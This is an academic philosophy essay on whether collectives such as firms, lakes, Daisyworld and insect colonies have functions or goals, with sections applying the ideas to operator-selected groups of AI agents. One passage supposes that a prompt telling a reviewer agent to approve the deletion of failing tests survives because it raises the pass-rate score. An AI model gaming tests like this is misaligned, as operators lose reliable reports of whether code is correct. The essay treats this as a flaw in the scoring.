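In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists could explain much of what firms do without assuming that managers know how to maximise profit. Firms that make a profit stay in business and the others close, so the survivors will tend to suit their circumstances even if every firm chose its methods at random. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road has them can predict which travellers will still be driving later.

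These travellers are more like the rocks on the beach than a population in Garson's sense, because a driver who runs out of petrol on an empty road would have run out whatever the others did. Firms fit Garson's sense better, since a customer who buys a loaf from one bakery usually doesn't also buy one from another. Alchian also noted that firms imitate successful rivals, which brings back something like copying.

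Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea in a 1982 book that compares a firm's *routines*, its regular ways of doing things, to genes. Profitable firms grow, so more of the industry comes to use their routines. Struggling firms look for new routines, often by copying other firms, so a routine can disappear without the firm going bankrupt.

Suppose a bakery counts its unsold loaves every evening and bakes accordingly the next morning. It wastes less bread than its rivals, charges less, and survives when some of them close. If it kept the routine or stayed in business because of the reduced waste, then reducing waste is the function of the counting. The staff's green aprons also survived, but they have no function of this kind if they made no difference. If a clerk miscounts, the routine has malfunctioned.

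A routine can have a function without benefiting anyone outside the firm. For example, a gym may survive partly because it makes memberships hard to cancel. The function of the difficult cancellation procedure is then to keep people paying, although members would be better off without it.

The level at which selection happens also matters. Garson cites the biologist David Sloan Wilson's example of sexual aggression in water striders, which selection may favour among individuals and oppose among groups. Something similar can happen in a firm. If managers keep whatever sales methods bring in the most contracts this quarter, a method may survive by signing up customers who never pay. Its function relative to the competition between sales methods is to produce contracts, even though it is a liability in the competition between firms. Garson accepts that functions can conflict in this way, so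 a claim about function should specify what was competing with what.

None of this gives the bread market a function, because the market doesn't compete with other markets for a place in a larger population, as the bakeries within it do with each other. Bakers' ability to learn from prices how much bread people want may be very useful, but usefulness alone isn't enough for a function. Some markets do compete with each other. Stock exchanges, for example, compete for the same traders, so an exchange's trading rules might have functions. Even then, those functions would be relative to the survival of that exchange, and it would not follow that the economy as a whole has a function.

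Such stories are easy to tell but hard to check, because a firm may survive through luck or a subsidy, and conditions may change before competition has eliminated many weaker firms. Some routines probably behave like the lizards' strategies. For example, a trading rule that makes money only while few people use it will attract imitators until it stops working.

### Elster's demand for a mechanism

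Social scientists have often explained institutions by their benefits without describing any selection. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of explanation in a 1978 book on Marx. On Cohen's reading, a society has the economic relations it has because they help its productive powers grow.

Jon Elster argued that an institution's benefits do not explain why it exists unless they help to maintain it. For a functional explanation, he required that the institution benefit some group, that nobody intended the benefit, that the group not recognise the institution as its source, and that the benefit maintain the institution through a causal loop that runs through the group. He thought very few explanations in social science met these conditions.

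Cohen replied that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism. If factories in an industry grow whenever larger factories would be cheaper to run, that is some reason to think they grow because the larger size saves money. Managers may have noticed the savings, or competition may have closed the small factories, and one can be fairly confident of the explanation without knowing which of these happened.

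I think Cohen is right about evidence in general, but Elster's worry remains, because something else could explain the pattern. For instance, cheap loans might pay for both larger factories and better machines that make large factories cheaper to run. More importantly for collectives, the kind of purpose involved depends on which of Cohen's two mechanisms was at work. The growth reflects the managers' intentions if they noticed the savings, whereas the savings are a selected effect if competition closed the small factories. So someone who claims that a practice has a function because of selection needs to name the mechanism, even if someone who claims only that its benefits somehow explain it does not.

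### Prompts that survive a score

The selection mechanism in a group of AI agents can be easy to identify because the operator built it. Suppose an operator writes ten versions of the instructions for the agent that reviews code. The operator runs the whole group with each version, keeps the three with the highest share of passed tests, writes variations on those, and repeats. After several rounds, all the surviving versions include a sentence telling the reviewer to ask for smaller changes. If they survived because smaller changes break fewer tests, then the function of that sentence is to prevent broken tests. Another sentence may have survived only because it was in the same prompt. The operator can find out what a sentence does now by deleting it and running the group again, but needs the records of earlier rounds to find out why it survived.

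The function depends on the score used for selection. Suppose a sentence telling the reviewer to approve the deletion of failing tests raises the share of passed tests. The operator wanted correct code, but the sentence survived because it raised the score, so raising the score is its selected effect. The sentence is working as selected, and the fault lies in the score, which can be raised by deleting tests without correcting the code.

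Which functions arise also depends on the level at which the operator applies the score. If the operator scores reviewers separately by how many faults they report, an instruction to report trivial faults may survive. If the operator scores only the group's overall result, that instruction may disappear because it slows everyone down. A way of dividing the work could then acquire a function too, since the operator is choosing between whole groups.

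Under Garson's revised definition, the theory applies when only three versions can survive, because they compete for places. But if the operator keeps every version that passes at least 80 percent of the tests, no version affects the chances of any other, so the theory doesn't apply, as with the rocks on the beach. It seems wrong to treat the two cases differently, since the sentence about smaller changes could survive for the same reason in both. Garson could reply that the theory is about biological functions, while prompts are artifacts, which get their functions from what people use them for. That reply would be consistent, but it would make the theory less useful for groups of AI agents.

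### From functional parts to a goal of the whole

The parts of a system can all have functions without the system having a goal that they serve. In the bread market, every bakery may have routines with functions, but each routine survived by helping its own bakery, often at the expense of another. The routines need not have survived by promoting any outcome for the market as a whole.

Even if all the functions are relative to the same whole, that isn't enough to show that the whole has a goal. For example, a bakery's routines might all have survived because they kept it in business, yet when its customers move away, it goes on baking the same bread in the same place until it closes. Its routines had functions that all contributed to the firm's survival, but nothing in the firm was directed at survival. Another bakery in the same position might change its recipes or move to a busier street,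 and try something else if that failed. Staying in business is much more plausibly a goal of the second bakery.

The inference needs the premise that the parts work together to steer the whole toward some outcome, changing what they do when the whole goes off course. That is enough on Nagel's account of goals, but not for someone who thinks goals require an inner representation. Either way, the premise concerns how the system works now. A history of selection is not necessary for it, since it can be true of a thermostat built yesterday, and not sufficient, since it is not true of the first bakery.

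The history of selection can still suggest which goal to look for, but it can also mislead. It would mislead about Wright's plankton, which track light rather than safety. Similarly, an operator might select groups of agents for passing tests and end up with a group that works to empty its list of failures. In ordinary runs, passing the tests also empties the list. To find out which goal the group has, the operator could delete entries from the list while the tests still fail and see whether the agents stop working.

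## Functions without selection, and the case of ecosystems

Ecologists say that the function of bacteria in a lake is to break down dead matter. Selection may explain why the bacteria do this, but hardly because it helps the lake, since a lake has no offspring and does not obviously compete with other lakes. The ecologists could still be right under two accounts of function that do not depend on a history of selection.

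### Contributions to a capacity

Cummins (1975) argued in *Functional Analysis* that a thing's function explains why it is there only if somebody put it there on purpose, whereas philosophers used to assume that this was true of functions in general. Suppose a stone from a ruined building fell onto a mosaic, and local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. The stone may well have the function of showing the time, but that is not why it is there.

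On Cummins's *causal-role* account, functions explain how a larger system manages to do something. An assembly line can make its product because each worker does a simpler job and the jobs are organised in the right way. A worker can do many other things, but the worker's function on the line is whatever helps explain the line's capacity. In general, a part x has the function of doing F in a system, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if x can do F and the analysis correctly explains that capacity partly by citing x's ability to do F.

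A shallow lake has the capacity to recycle phosphorus. Plants take it up, grazers eat the plants and release some of it in their waste, and bacteria free the rest from dead matter so that plants can use it again. Each group has a function relative to this capacity.

But the lake can also turn turbid, meaning cloudy with algae and mud. Suppose fertiliser washes in from nearby farms. Grazers thin out the plants, bacteria release phosphorus from the dead ones, and the algae that feed on it shade the plants that remain. The same method now gives these groups functions in turning the lake turbid. These functions don't contradict the earlier ones, because each is relative to the capacity the investigator chooses to explain.

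Cummins put some limits on the choice. The heart's beat helps explain the circulatory system's throbbing noise, but calling noise-making the heart's function sounds strained because the parts' noises are so similar to the whole's. An analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's capacity and different in kind, and when much depends on how the parts are organised. Turning turbid does well by this standard, so the limits do not exclude it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some commentators welcome assigning functions to parts that contribute to bad outcomes such as disease, while others think this departs too far from what biologists mean by "function".

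*Functions in Ecosystem Ecology* (Odenbaugh 2019) defends the causal-role account for ecosystems and applies it to experiments on biodiversity. The main rival accounts require that an ecosystem's parts either maintain one another or help it persist. Ecologists rarely give evidence of either, as *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology* (Odenbaugh 2018) points out. This is a good reason to think that ecologists' talk of functions does not commit them to the view that ecosystems have goals.

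In *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions*, Morrow (2022) agrees with much of this but thinks Cummins's definition counts too many things as functions. Ecologists say that deer have the function of browsing but not of overbrowsing, although overbrowsing explains a great deal about some forests. Similarly, sea otters have the function of eating urchins but not of eliminating them. Morrow therefore counts an activity as a function only if the species could carry it on in every likely regime of the ecosystem that includes that species. A *regime* is an overall state of organisation, such as forest or prairie. Deer browse in any forest, but they overbrowse only where there are too many of them. Ecologists' interests partly determine which regimes matter. For example, forest ecologists usually ignore what would happen if a shopping mall replaced the forest.

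The condition matches how ecologists talk, but it doesn't tell us what a lake is for. Algae photosynthesise in both clear and turbid lakes, so photosynthesis is one of the algae's functions, and it helps to explain both the recycling of phosphorus and the loss of the plants. Morrow's account also doesn't allow anything to malfunction. If deer are destroying a forest, each one is browsing as usual, and the damage happens because there are too many of them.

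### Parts and wholes that maintain each other

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to explain functions without appealing to past selection. They want a part's function to explain why the part exists and to set a standard that the part can fail to meet, both of which Cummins gave up.

One of Mossio and colleagues' simpler examples is a candle flame. Burning wax produces heat, which vaporises more wax, keeps the vapour hot enough to burn and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen, so the flame maintains some of the conditions it needs to exist. They call this circular dependence *organisational closure*. The system is closed only in the sense that its causes form a loop, since wax and oxygen still go in and smoke comes out.

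A flame has closure, but its parts have no functions, because everything in it contributes to the same overall pattern. A living cell is different. It makes a membrane, which keeps its contents concentrated, and DNA, which serves as a template for proteins. A part has a function, on this account, if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
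3. The system produces several parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions, since it keeps the body alive by pumping blood and the body keeps the heart alive. Oxygen is just as necessary, but the body does not produce it, so it is useful without having a function. A heart malfunctions when the body still maintains it but it no longer pumps blood as the body needs. On this account, unlike the selected-effects theory, an organ that has become useless loses its function, however strongly selection once favoured it. More surprisingly, noses can have the secondary function of holding up glasses, if a person's way of life depends on glasses and also helps maintain the nose.

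For Mossio and colleagues, the goal states of a self-maintaining system are the stable states through which it can exist. This excludes the marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom but would exist just as well anywhere else. But it seems to include the flame, and Garson has objected that many simple systems that nobody would call alive also have closure.

### From bodies to lakes

In 2014 Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani extended the account to ecosystems, using a later version of closure based on *constraints*. A constraint directs a flow of matter or energy while staying much the same, as a pipe directs water. A set of constraints has closure if each one depends on another in the set and has another that depends on it. In a lake, plants direct carbon from the air and water into their tissues, grazers direct some of it into their own bodies, and bacteria break down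 the remains of both. The grazers depend on the plants, the bacteria on the remains, and the plants on nutrients that the bacteria release. Each group therefore has a function in maintaining the whole.

One objection is that it is often unclear where an ecosystem ends. Streams carry nutrients into a lake, birds carry fish out, and insects hatch in the water and fly away. Christopher Lean argued in 2021 that closure is therefore rare in ecosystems and mostly confined to small ones with a few populations living close together. The 2014 paper's example was the small pool of rainwater that collects in the leaves of a bromeliad.

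Defenders reply that closure does not require a sealed system. An animal depends on air and sunlight that it does not produce, and only some of the constraints have to depend on one another. The defenders suggest looking for closure in the *modules* of ecological networks, which are groups of species with more links to one another than to outsiders. In 2007 Jens Olesen and colleagues examined 51 networks of plants and pollinators, covering almost 10,000 species. They found modules in 29 of the networks, and the modules averaged 32 species. This suggests that tightly connected groups need not be tiny. But a bee may visit many flowers in its module without needing any particular one of them, so frequent interaction is not enough for closure, and the defenders present modules only as a first step.

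Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez raised a different objection in 2016. They argued that the organisational account is really *etiological*, meaning that it defines functions by their causal history, as Wright did. Sperm do nothing to maintain the animal that produces them, so they seem to fail the account's first condition. To include them, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno extended the account in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011), so that parents and offspring can belong to one self-maintaining organisation. But then a male has sperm because the sperm of earlier males fertilised eggs, which is the kind of explanation Wright had in mind. Artiga and Martínez think the point also holds within a single life. Today's pumping cannot explain why a heart exists today, so the explanation is presumably that it pumped yesterday.

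Mossio and colleagues had already said that their account agrees with Wright's analysis, and claimed to combine the etiological view with Cummins's. Artiga and Martínez are probably right that the explanation needs some history, but it need not be a history of selection. Yesterday's pumping can help explain why a heart exists today even without a population of competing hearts. For a lake that does not compete with other lakes, whether the account requires selection matters more than whether it counts as etiological. The account also avoids Boorse's counterexamples to Wright. Obesity may persist by preventing exercise, but preventing exercise does not help to maintain the body, so the account does not treat it as a function.

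### A lake with two ways to last

Many shallow lakes can be either clear or turbid with the same supply of nutrients, as Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained in 1993. In a clear lake, light reaches the bottom and plants grow there. The plants help keep the water clear by holding down the mud, competing with algae for nutrients and sheltering small animals that eat algae. In a turbid lake, algae and mud block the light, so the plants cannot grow back. Without plants, waves and bottom-feeding fish stir up more mud.

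A small disturbance to a clear or turbid lake tends to die out, but a large one can shift the lake into the other state. So cutting off the fertiliser that made a lake turbid may not clear it. The nutrients often have to fall well below the level at which the plants disappeared, or somebody has to remove many of the fish.

If closure is enough for a goal, then the clear lake's goal is to stay clear and the turbid lake's goal is to stay turbid. Mossio and colleagues can describe this because they allow a single kind of system to have several *regimes of self-maintenance*. A person who loses their sight, for example, survives by finding new ways of getting about. If a lake is like that person, clear water and turbid water are two means of surviving, and neither is the lake's goal. But one could also say that clear water was essential to the first lake, so that when the water turned turbid,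 that lake ceased to exist and another took its place.

Facts about the water and the fish do not determine which description is right. Mossio and colleagues accept that the context determines which regimes belong to a given kind of system, so the investigator keeps some of the freedom that Cummins's account allows. The investigator now chooses which changes count as ones the lake survives. This choice is more constrained than choosing which capacity to explain, as under Cummins, because both states of the lake maintain themselves and most imaginable states do not. The preference for the clear state comes from swimmers, anglers and people who like water plants, not from this constraint.

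Morrow adds a difficulty about the change itself. Earthworms introduced to parts of North America eat leaf litter and can push a forest into a new regime. During the shift, they work against the forest's present organisation, so under the organisational account it seems that litter-eating cannot be their function until the new regime has settled. Yet ecologists call it a function throughout. Algae in a lake that is turning turbid raise the same difficulty.

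### Daisyworld

According to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, life keeps the whole planet fit for life. Critics asked how organisms could regulate a planet without either foresight or selection among planets. One critic, Ford Doolittle, much later argued that persistence can be a kind of selection. In 1983 Andrew Watson and Lovelock answered the critics with *Daisyworld*, a model of an imaginary planet whose only life is black and white daisies.

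Let w and b be the fractions of the planet that white and black daisies cover, and x = 1 − w − b the fraction of bare ground. Each colour spreads at a rate β that depends on the temperature of its own patches, and dies at a rate of 0.3:

dw/dt = w(xβ_w − 0.3)

db/dt = b(xβ_b − 0.3)

Both colours grow best at 22.5 °C. At a local temperature T,

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

and growth stops below 5 °C and above 40 °C. White daisies reflect 75 percent of sunlight, bare ground 50 percent and black daisies 25 percent, so the planet as a whole reflects A = 0.75w + 0.5x + 0.25b. Its temperature T_p follows from the balance between the heat it radiates and the sunlight it absorbs:

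σ(T_p + 273)⁴ = 917 × L × (1 − A)

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 917 is the sunlight in watts per square metre, and L is the sun's brightness, with 1 as the standard value. White patches are cooler than the planet and black ones are warmer. In simplified form, a patch that reflects a fraction a of its sunlight has the temperature T_p + 20(A − a).

The daisies together regulate the planet's temperature, though no daisy responds to it directly. If the sun brightens, black patches overheat first, so white daisies spread and the planet reflects more light. At a solar luminosity of L = 1, the planet settles at about 22 °C, with 40 percent of the ground covered by white daisies and 27 percent by black. At L = 1.2, it settles at about 20 °C, with 58 percent white and 10 percent black. A bare planet would warm from 27 to 41 °C over the same range.

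So the planet cools slightly as the sun gets brighter, which is odd if its goal is a particular temperature. This happens because both colours can hold steady only if they grow equally fast. Their patches must then be equally far from 22.5 °C, on opposite sides, and the last rule keeps them 10 degrees apart. White patches therefore stay at 17.5 °C and black ones at 27.5 °C while both colours survive, and the planet's temperature drifts from about 26 down to 19 °C. The regulation fails at a brightness of about 1.56, when the white daisies, the only ones left, suddenly die out and the temperature jumps from 31 to 62 °C. They cannot return until the brightness falls to about 1.22, so between those two values the planet has two stable states, like the lake.

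If both colours instead grow best at 17.5 °C, the planet settles at about 16 °C rather than 22 °C at L = 1. If only the white daisies change, it settles at an intermediate temperature, about 19 °C. The regulated temperature thus depends on the daisies' growth curves, but it is not a temperature that either colour is adapted to maintain. In the original model, each colour lives 5 degrees away from the temperature at which it grows best.

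Daisyworld shows that local growth can regulate a planet's temperature without foresight or selection among planets, but the result looks more like an equilibrium than a goal. It would be wrong to say that the daisies aim to keep the planet at 22 °C. The case for attributing this goal to the planet is that it returns to 22 °C after many disturbances and that changing the daisies can redirect it. But someone who predicted the planet's behaviour from that goal would expect a brighter sun to leave it at 22 °C or a little warmer, when in fact it becomes cooler. "The daisies spread until growth balances death" correctly predicts this cooling.

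### What an ecosystem can have

On Nagel's account, a clear lake has the goal of being clear to the extent that it returns to being clear after disturbances, and a turbid lake has the goal of being turbid in the same sense. Both goals are little more than stable equilibria.

In an ecosystem, the selected-effects theory assigns functions mainly to the traits of organisms. Under a bright sun, white daisies spread because they cool their own ground. Cooling the planet also helps black daisies, so it does not explain why white daisies outcompete them and is not the function of being white. The parts of an ecosystem could have functions for the ecosystem itself only if selection can act on whole ecosystems, perhaps because some persist longer than others.

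On the causal-role account, white daisies have the function of cooling the planet, relative to the planet's capacity to regulate its temperature. They also have a function relative to any other capacity that their whiteness helps to explain. The planet has no goal, and would have a function only as part of some larger system.

On the organisational account, if Daisyworld has closure, white daisies have the function of cooling the planet, because cooling helps maintain the conditions in which daisies grow. Black daisies have a function too, even under a bright sun, because at L = 1.2 white daisies alone would cool the planet to about 15 °C, which is too cold for them to grow well. An ecosystem with closure can also have a goal of its own, but only the goal of continuing to exist as the kind of system it is. People usually mean more than this when they say that a lake aims at a balance, since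 a lake full of algae, with no plants and few kinds of fish, could meet that goal for decades.

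## When the parts of a whole serve one goal

In a lake, the plankton's traits for escaping fish work against the fish's traits for catching plankton. The parts of a single fish work together much better, since its eyes, fins and jaws all help it survive and breed. Okasha calls this condition *unity of purpose*, and argues that without it, we cannot infer a goal of the whole from the functions of its parts.

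### From traits to organisms

Okasha's argument begins by distinguishing functions, which belong to traits, from goals, which belong to whole organisms. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, which a biologist can work out without considering the rest of the meerkat. The meerkat, rather than its call, wants to warn its companions.

Saying that an animal pursues a goal implies that its traits not only have functions but also contribute to one overall goal. Evolutionary biologists usually take this goal to be fitness, roughly the animal's success in passing on its genes. If the traits served incompatible ends, each could still have a function, but the animal as a whole would not be pursuing a single goal. Whether the functions fit together is an empirical matter, and Okasha thinks they do only if the genes behind the different traits benefit from the same outcomes.

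The goals in this argument are the kind biologists mean when they say a worker bee "wants" the queen's offspring to survive. Okasha thinks this way of talking captures a real pattern, because the traits of most organisms work together.

The parts of a whole don't always serve the same goal. In some male flies of the species *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, genes on the X chromosome disrupt the production of sperm that carry a Y chromosome. These flies make far fewer working sperm than normal males, but all the sperm that remain carry the X. Most of the fly's other traits, such as its mating behaviour, help it to reproduce, but the lack of Y-bearing sperm helps only the X chromosome.

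Another of Okasha's examples is an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The fluke makes the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The ant's foraging still serves its own survival, so the ant behaves as if it had two incompatible goals.

Some conflict of this kind exists in many species, so if having goals required perfect unity, few organisms would have them. Okasha does not require it, but the philosopher Robert Wilson, reviewing Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that the condition is then hard to apply. In some flowering plants, for example, mitochondrial genes make the plant male-sterile, which helps those genes spread. Okasha says sterility is a goal of the genes, not of the plant. Wilson asks why one shouldn't say that the plant has a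 single goal and merely tolerates the genes.

The word "tolerates" gives no evidence of unity, because it would apply just as well if the genes had taken over much more of the plant. But Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees, so a claim that a collective has a goal should specify which of its activities the goal is supposed to explain.

### How bodies and bee colonies suppress conflict

Most animals are unified enough for biologists to ignore the exceptions, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict. One way is to grow from a single cell, so that all the animal's cells carry the same genes, apart from new mutations. A liver cell will never have descendants in the next generation, but the eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Some cells can therefore keep the body alive while others reproduce, without any of them losing out genetically.

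The animal's two copies of each chromosome can still compete. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally prevents this by giving each copy an equal chance of getting into one. When the chances are equal, a gene can spread only by helping the whole animal or its relatives reproduce. The fly's sperm-killing genes make the chances unequal, so they can spread without helping the fly.

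Bee colonies have a harder time serving one goal because their members are not identical. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler called insect colonies *superorganisms* in 1911 because their members seem to act as a unit. The idea fell into disrepute in the 1970s and 1980s, when biologists discovered that workers often manipulate reproduction in their own favour at the colony's expense (Wenseleers, 2009, *The Superorganism Revisited*).

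A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so two workers have an average relatedness of only about 0.3, on a scale where clones have 1 and full sisters in these species 0.75. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, explain how many workers one should expect to lay eggs if nobody interferes. In a large colony where egg-laying workers do no other work, the proportion should settle at

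(1 − r)/(1 + r)

where r is the relatedness between workers. This gives 0 for clones, 14 percent for full sisters and 54 percent for honeybees. In fact, only 0.01 to 0.1 percent of honeybee workers lay eggs in a colony with a queen.

Policing explains most of the difference. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to its own sons, 0.25 to the queen's sons and about 0.15 to other workers' sons. Each worker would benefit from laying eggs, but also benefits from eating other workers' eggs. Since few of these eggs survive, workers gain almost nothing by laying them and mostly don't try. Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude that much of the altruism in insect colonies is enforced rather than voluntary.

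When a honeybee colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40 percent of the workers lay eggs. This is an imperfect test, because the colony is dying and its workers have less to gain from doing anything else. But even in colonies with queens, across nine wasp species and the honeybee, fewer workers lay eggs in the species with more effective policing.

Honeybees enforce the division of labour between queens and workers too. If female larvae could choose, about half should become queens, but only about 0.01 percent do, because adult workers give most of them too little food. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so the adults cannot control the larvae in this way. Theory predicts that 20 percent of female larvae should become queens, and up to 20 percent do. The colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the workers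 kill the rest. Producing so many surplus queens would make little sense if everything in the colony served the goal of founding new colonies.

Policing does not have to come from a central authority. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, filmed eight wasp colonies and found that 91 percent of the workers' eggs disappeared within 16 hours, compared with 4 percent of the queen's. The queen and the workers each did about half of the policing. Some of it may not have been for the colony's benefit, since some workers that attacked an egg-laying worker had just laid an egg themselves.

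### Cooperation can spread without a group goal

Colonies also compete with each other, but this competition isn't enough to give them goals, as a small example shows.

Suppose there are two groups of ten, with eight cooperators in Group 1 and two in Group 2. Each member has 1 + 2p offspring, where p is the proportion of cooperators in its group, minus 0.5 if it cooperates. Offspring stay in their parent's group and behave as their parent did.

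| | Cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per non-cooperator | Cooperators in next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 16.8 of 22 (76%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 of 13 (14%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 18.6 of 35 (53%) |

Cooperators become less common in each group but more common overall, because the group with more cooperators grows faster. The multilevel Price equation, which George Price published in 1972, separates the two effects:

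w̄Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E[Cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)]

Here w̄ is the average number of offspring and Δp is the change in the overall proportion of cooperators. The covariance Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) measures the extent to which groups with a higher proportion of cooperators have more offspring per member. The other term measures selection within groups. It is the average, across groups, of the covariance between being a cooperator and number of offspring. In the example, selection between groups contributes 0.135 and selection within groups contributes −0.08. Dividing their sum, 0.055, by w̄ = 1.75 gives the rise of about 3 percentage points.

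A group of cooperators would have 2.5 offspring per member, more than any other group. Yet cooperators become less common in both groups, the opposite of what we would expect if each group aimed to have as many offspring as possible. Even the overall rise in cooperators is temporary if the groups never mix or split. The overall proportion of cooperators reaches about 58 percent after three generations and then falls, because by then almost everyone is in Group 1, where cooperators are becoming less common.

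Suppose that something evened out reproduction within each group, so that every member of Group 1 had 2.2 offspring and every member of Group 2 had 1.3. Selection within the groups would disappear, and cooperators would rise to 58 percent of the total population in a single generation without their share falling in either group.

### When a group can count as a maximising agent

In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen worked out when natural selection justifies treating a group as an agent with a goal. They model a large population of equal-sized groups that interact only by competing for places in the next generation. A group's genes determine its traits, which determine its expected number of offspring. The model leaves out mutation and unfair meiosis. Gardner and Grafen treat the group's traits as its strategy and its expected number of offspring as its *maximand*,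 the quantity it behaves as if it were maximising. They then ask whether this picture matches what natural selection does, and they break the match into six links. In these links, a group is "optimal" if no possible group would have more offspring.

| Link between the picture and natural selection | Clones | Equal expected reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| If all groups are optimal, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes |
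| If all groups are optimal, no rare new gene can spread | Yes | Yes |
| If all groups fall equally short, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes |
| If all groups fall equally short, some rare new gene could spread | Yes | No |
| If groups differ, each gene's change depends on its covariance with group success | Yes | Yes |
| If selection changes nothing and no new gene can spread, all groups are optimal | Yes | No |

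All six links hold when the members of each group are clones. Four hold when the members differ genetically but have the same expected number of offspring. If members differ in both respects, as in the example with cooperators, none of the links holds in general. A colony with one queen and thousands of sterile workers can still meet the condition of equal expected offspring, provided that all its members started with the same prospects.

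Two links fail for groups whose members reproduce equally but are not clones, because some improvements require several members to carry a new gene. While the gene is rare, its carriers seldom end up in the same group, so groups can be stuck with traits that are not the best possible. Clonal groups do not have this problem, because if one member carries a new gene, they all do.

No real group meets either condition perfectly. Gardner and Grafen think the picture is still useful where selection within groups is negligible, and they give the honeybee colony as a likely case because its policing is so thorough. They think a colony can qualify without sterile workers. They also think having sterile workers is not enough, because even sterile workers can conflict over matters such as the ratio of males to females.

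In *Group adaptation, formal Darwinism and contextual analysis*, Okasha and Paternotte (2012) argue that the verdict on clones depends on which genes one considers. If "no gene" covers every gene that the members might have had, the links hold exactly when the members of each group have equal fitness, assuming that the several mutations needed for an improvement can occur together. Being clones then helps only if it makes the members' fitness equal. If only the genes actually present count, clones have an advantage. Suppose that groups with two A members and two B members do better than groups of all A or all B, which do as well as each other. The groups differ in success, yet neither gene becomes more common.

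Okasha and Paternotte also worry that the links could hold for the wrong reason. Aphids in a clonal group may ignore each other and have equal numbers of offspring only because they are equally well adapted. The biologist George Williams made a similar point in 1966 by contrasting a fleet herd of deer with a herd of fleet deer. Okasha and Paternotte propose asking what would happen if some members had different genes. If those members would have more or fewer offspring than the rest, the group's members reproduced equally only because they were alike. If something in the group would still even out reproduction, the group itself is suppressing competition.

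### Is policing for the colony?

Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing is not a group adaptation (a trait that evolved for the benefit of the group). They argue that a colony cannot have adaptations of its own until something has suppressed selection within it, so policing had to come first. It must have evolved for another reason, such as the advantage each worker gains by removing the eggs of less closely related rivals.

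The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson take a different view in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*. They count a trait as a group adaptation if it evolved because selection between groups dominated selection within them. Suppose that punishing cheats benefits the group but leaves punishers worse off than other members of their group. Punishment can then spread only through selection between groups. If it became nearly universal in this way, Sober and Wilson would call it a group adaptation, even though some selection within groups had continued throughout.

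Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, traces the dispute to different thresholds for group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen require selection within groups to be absent, or in practice negligible, whereas Sober and Wilson require only that it be less than half of total selection. In the example with cooperators, selection between groups was the stronger force, at 0.135 against 0.08. If new groups kept forming in a way that preserved this advantage until nearly everyone cooperated, cooperation would be a group adaptation for Sober and Wilson but not for Gardner and Grafen. Clarke finds both positions consistent and thinks no fact could show which definition is right. Sober and Wilson want to describe conflicts between levels, while Gardner and Grafen want all of a thing's adaptations to share a purpose.

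The stricter threshold seems better for deciding whether a group has a goal. A group can have an adaptation in Sober and Wilson's sense while many of its other traits work against it, so finding an adaptation does not show that the group's traits serve a common purpose. As Clarke points out, Sober and Wilson also require "functional organisation" before they call a group an organism, and it is unclear what common purpose they think this involves.

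Policing may have evolved for different reasons in different species. Relatedness can explain it in honeybees. Tree wasp workers also police, even though most tree wasp queens mate with only one male, which makes workers more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists had paid too little attention to the harm egg-laying workers do to the colony, and *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that workers police partly to make the colony more efficient. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a comparison of over 100 species in which policing was more common where relatedness favours it, though they agree that relatedness leaves much unexplained. Whatever policing evolved for, it now reduces conflict within the colony, which strengthens the case that the colony has a goal.

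### Collectives that did not evolve

Okasha's point about inference applies to any collective, including a committee or a group of AI agents. Even if every part has a function, the collective lacks unity of purpose if the parts work against each other.

The bees also show that a group can be unified even when its members have different interests. Each member of a committee might prefer to give a contract to a relative, but the committee may still reliably choose the best bid if the rules make members leave the room when a relative's bid comes up. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) found that effective policing can lead insects to stop trying to reproduce, and they expect their conclusions to apply to other kinds of societies.

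The distinction between selection within and between groups applies wherever something gets copied. If an operator scores only whole groups of AI agents, there is no selection within the groups. A group could still fail to improve if that required changing two agents' instructions together, but the operator, unlike natural selection, can rewrite both at once.

Relatedness carries over to AI much less well. Clones have common interests because their genes do equally well whichever of them reproduces, but copies of an AI model have no comparable reason to cooperate. If an operator tells one copy to get the best price for a buyer and another to get the best price for the seller, they will probably work against each other. Two different models with the same instructions may work together well. Training may give copies some common tendencies, but a group of copies does not necessarily have unity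 of purpose.

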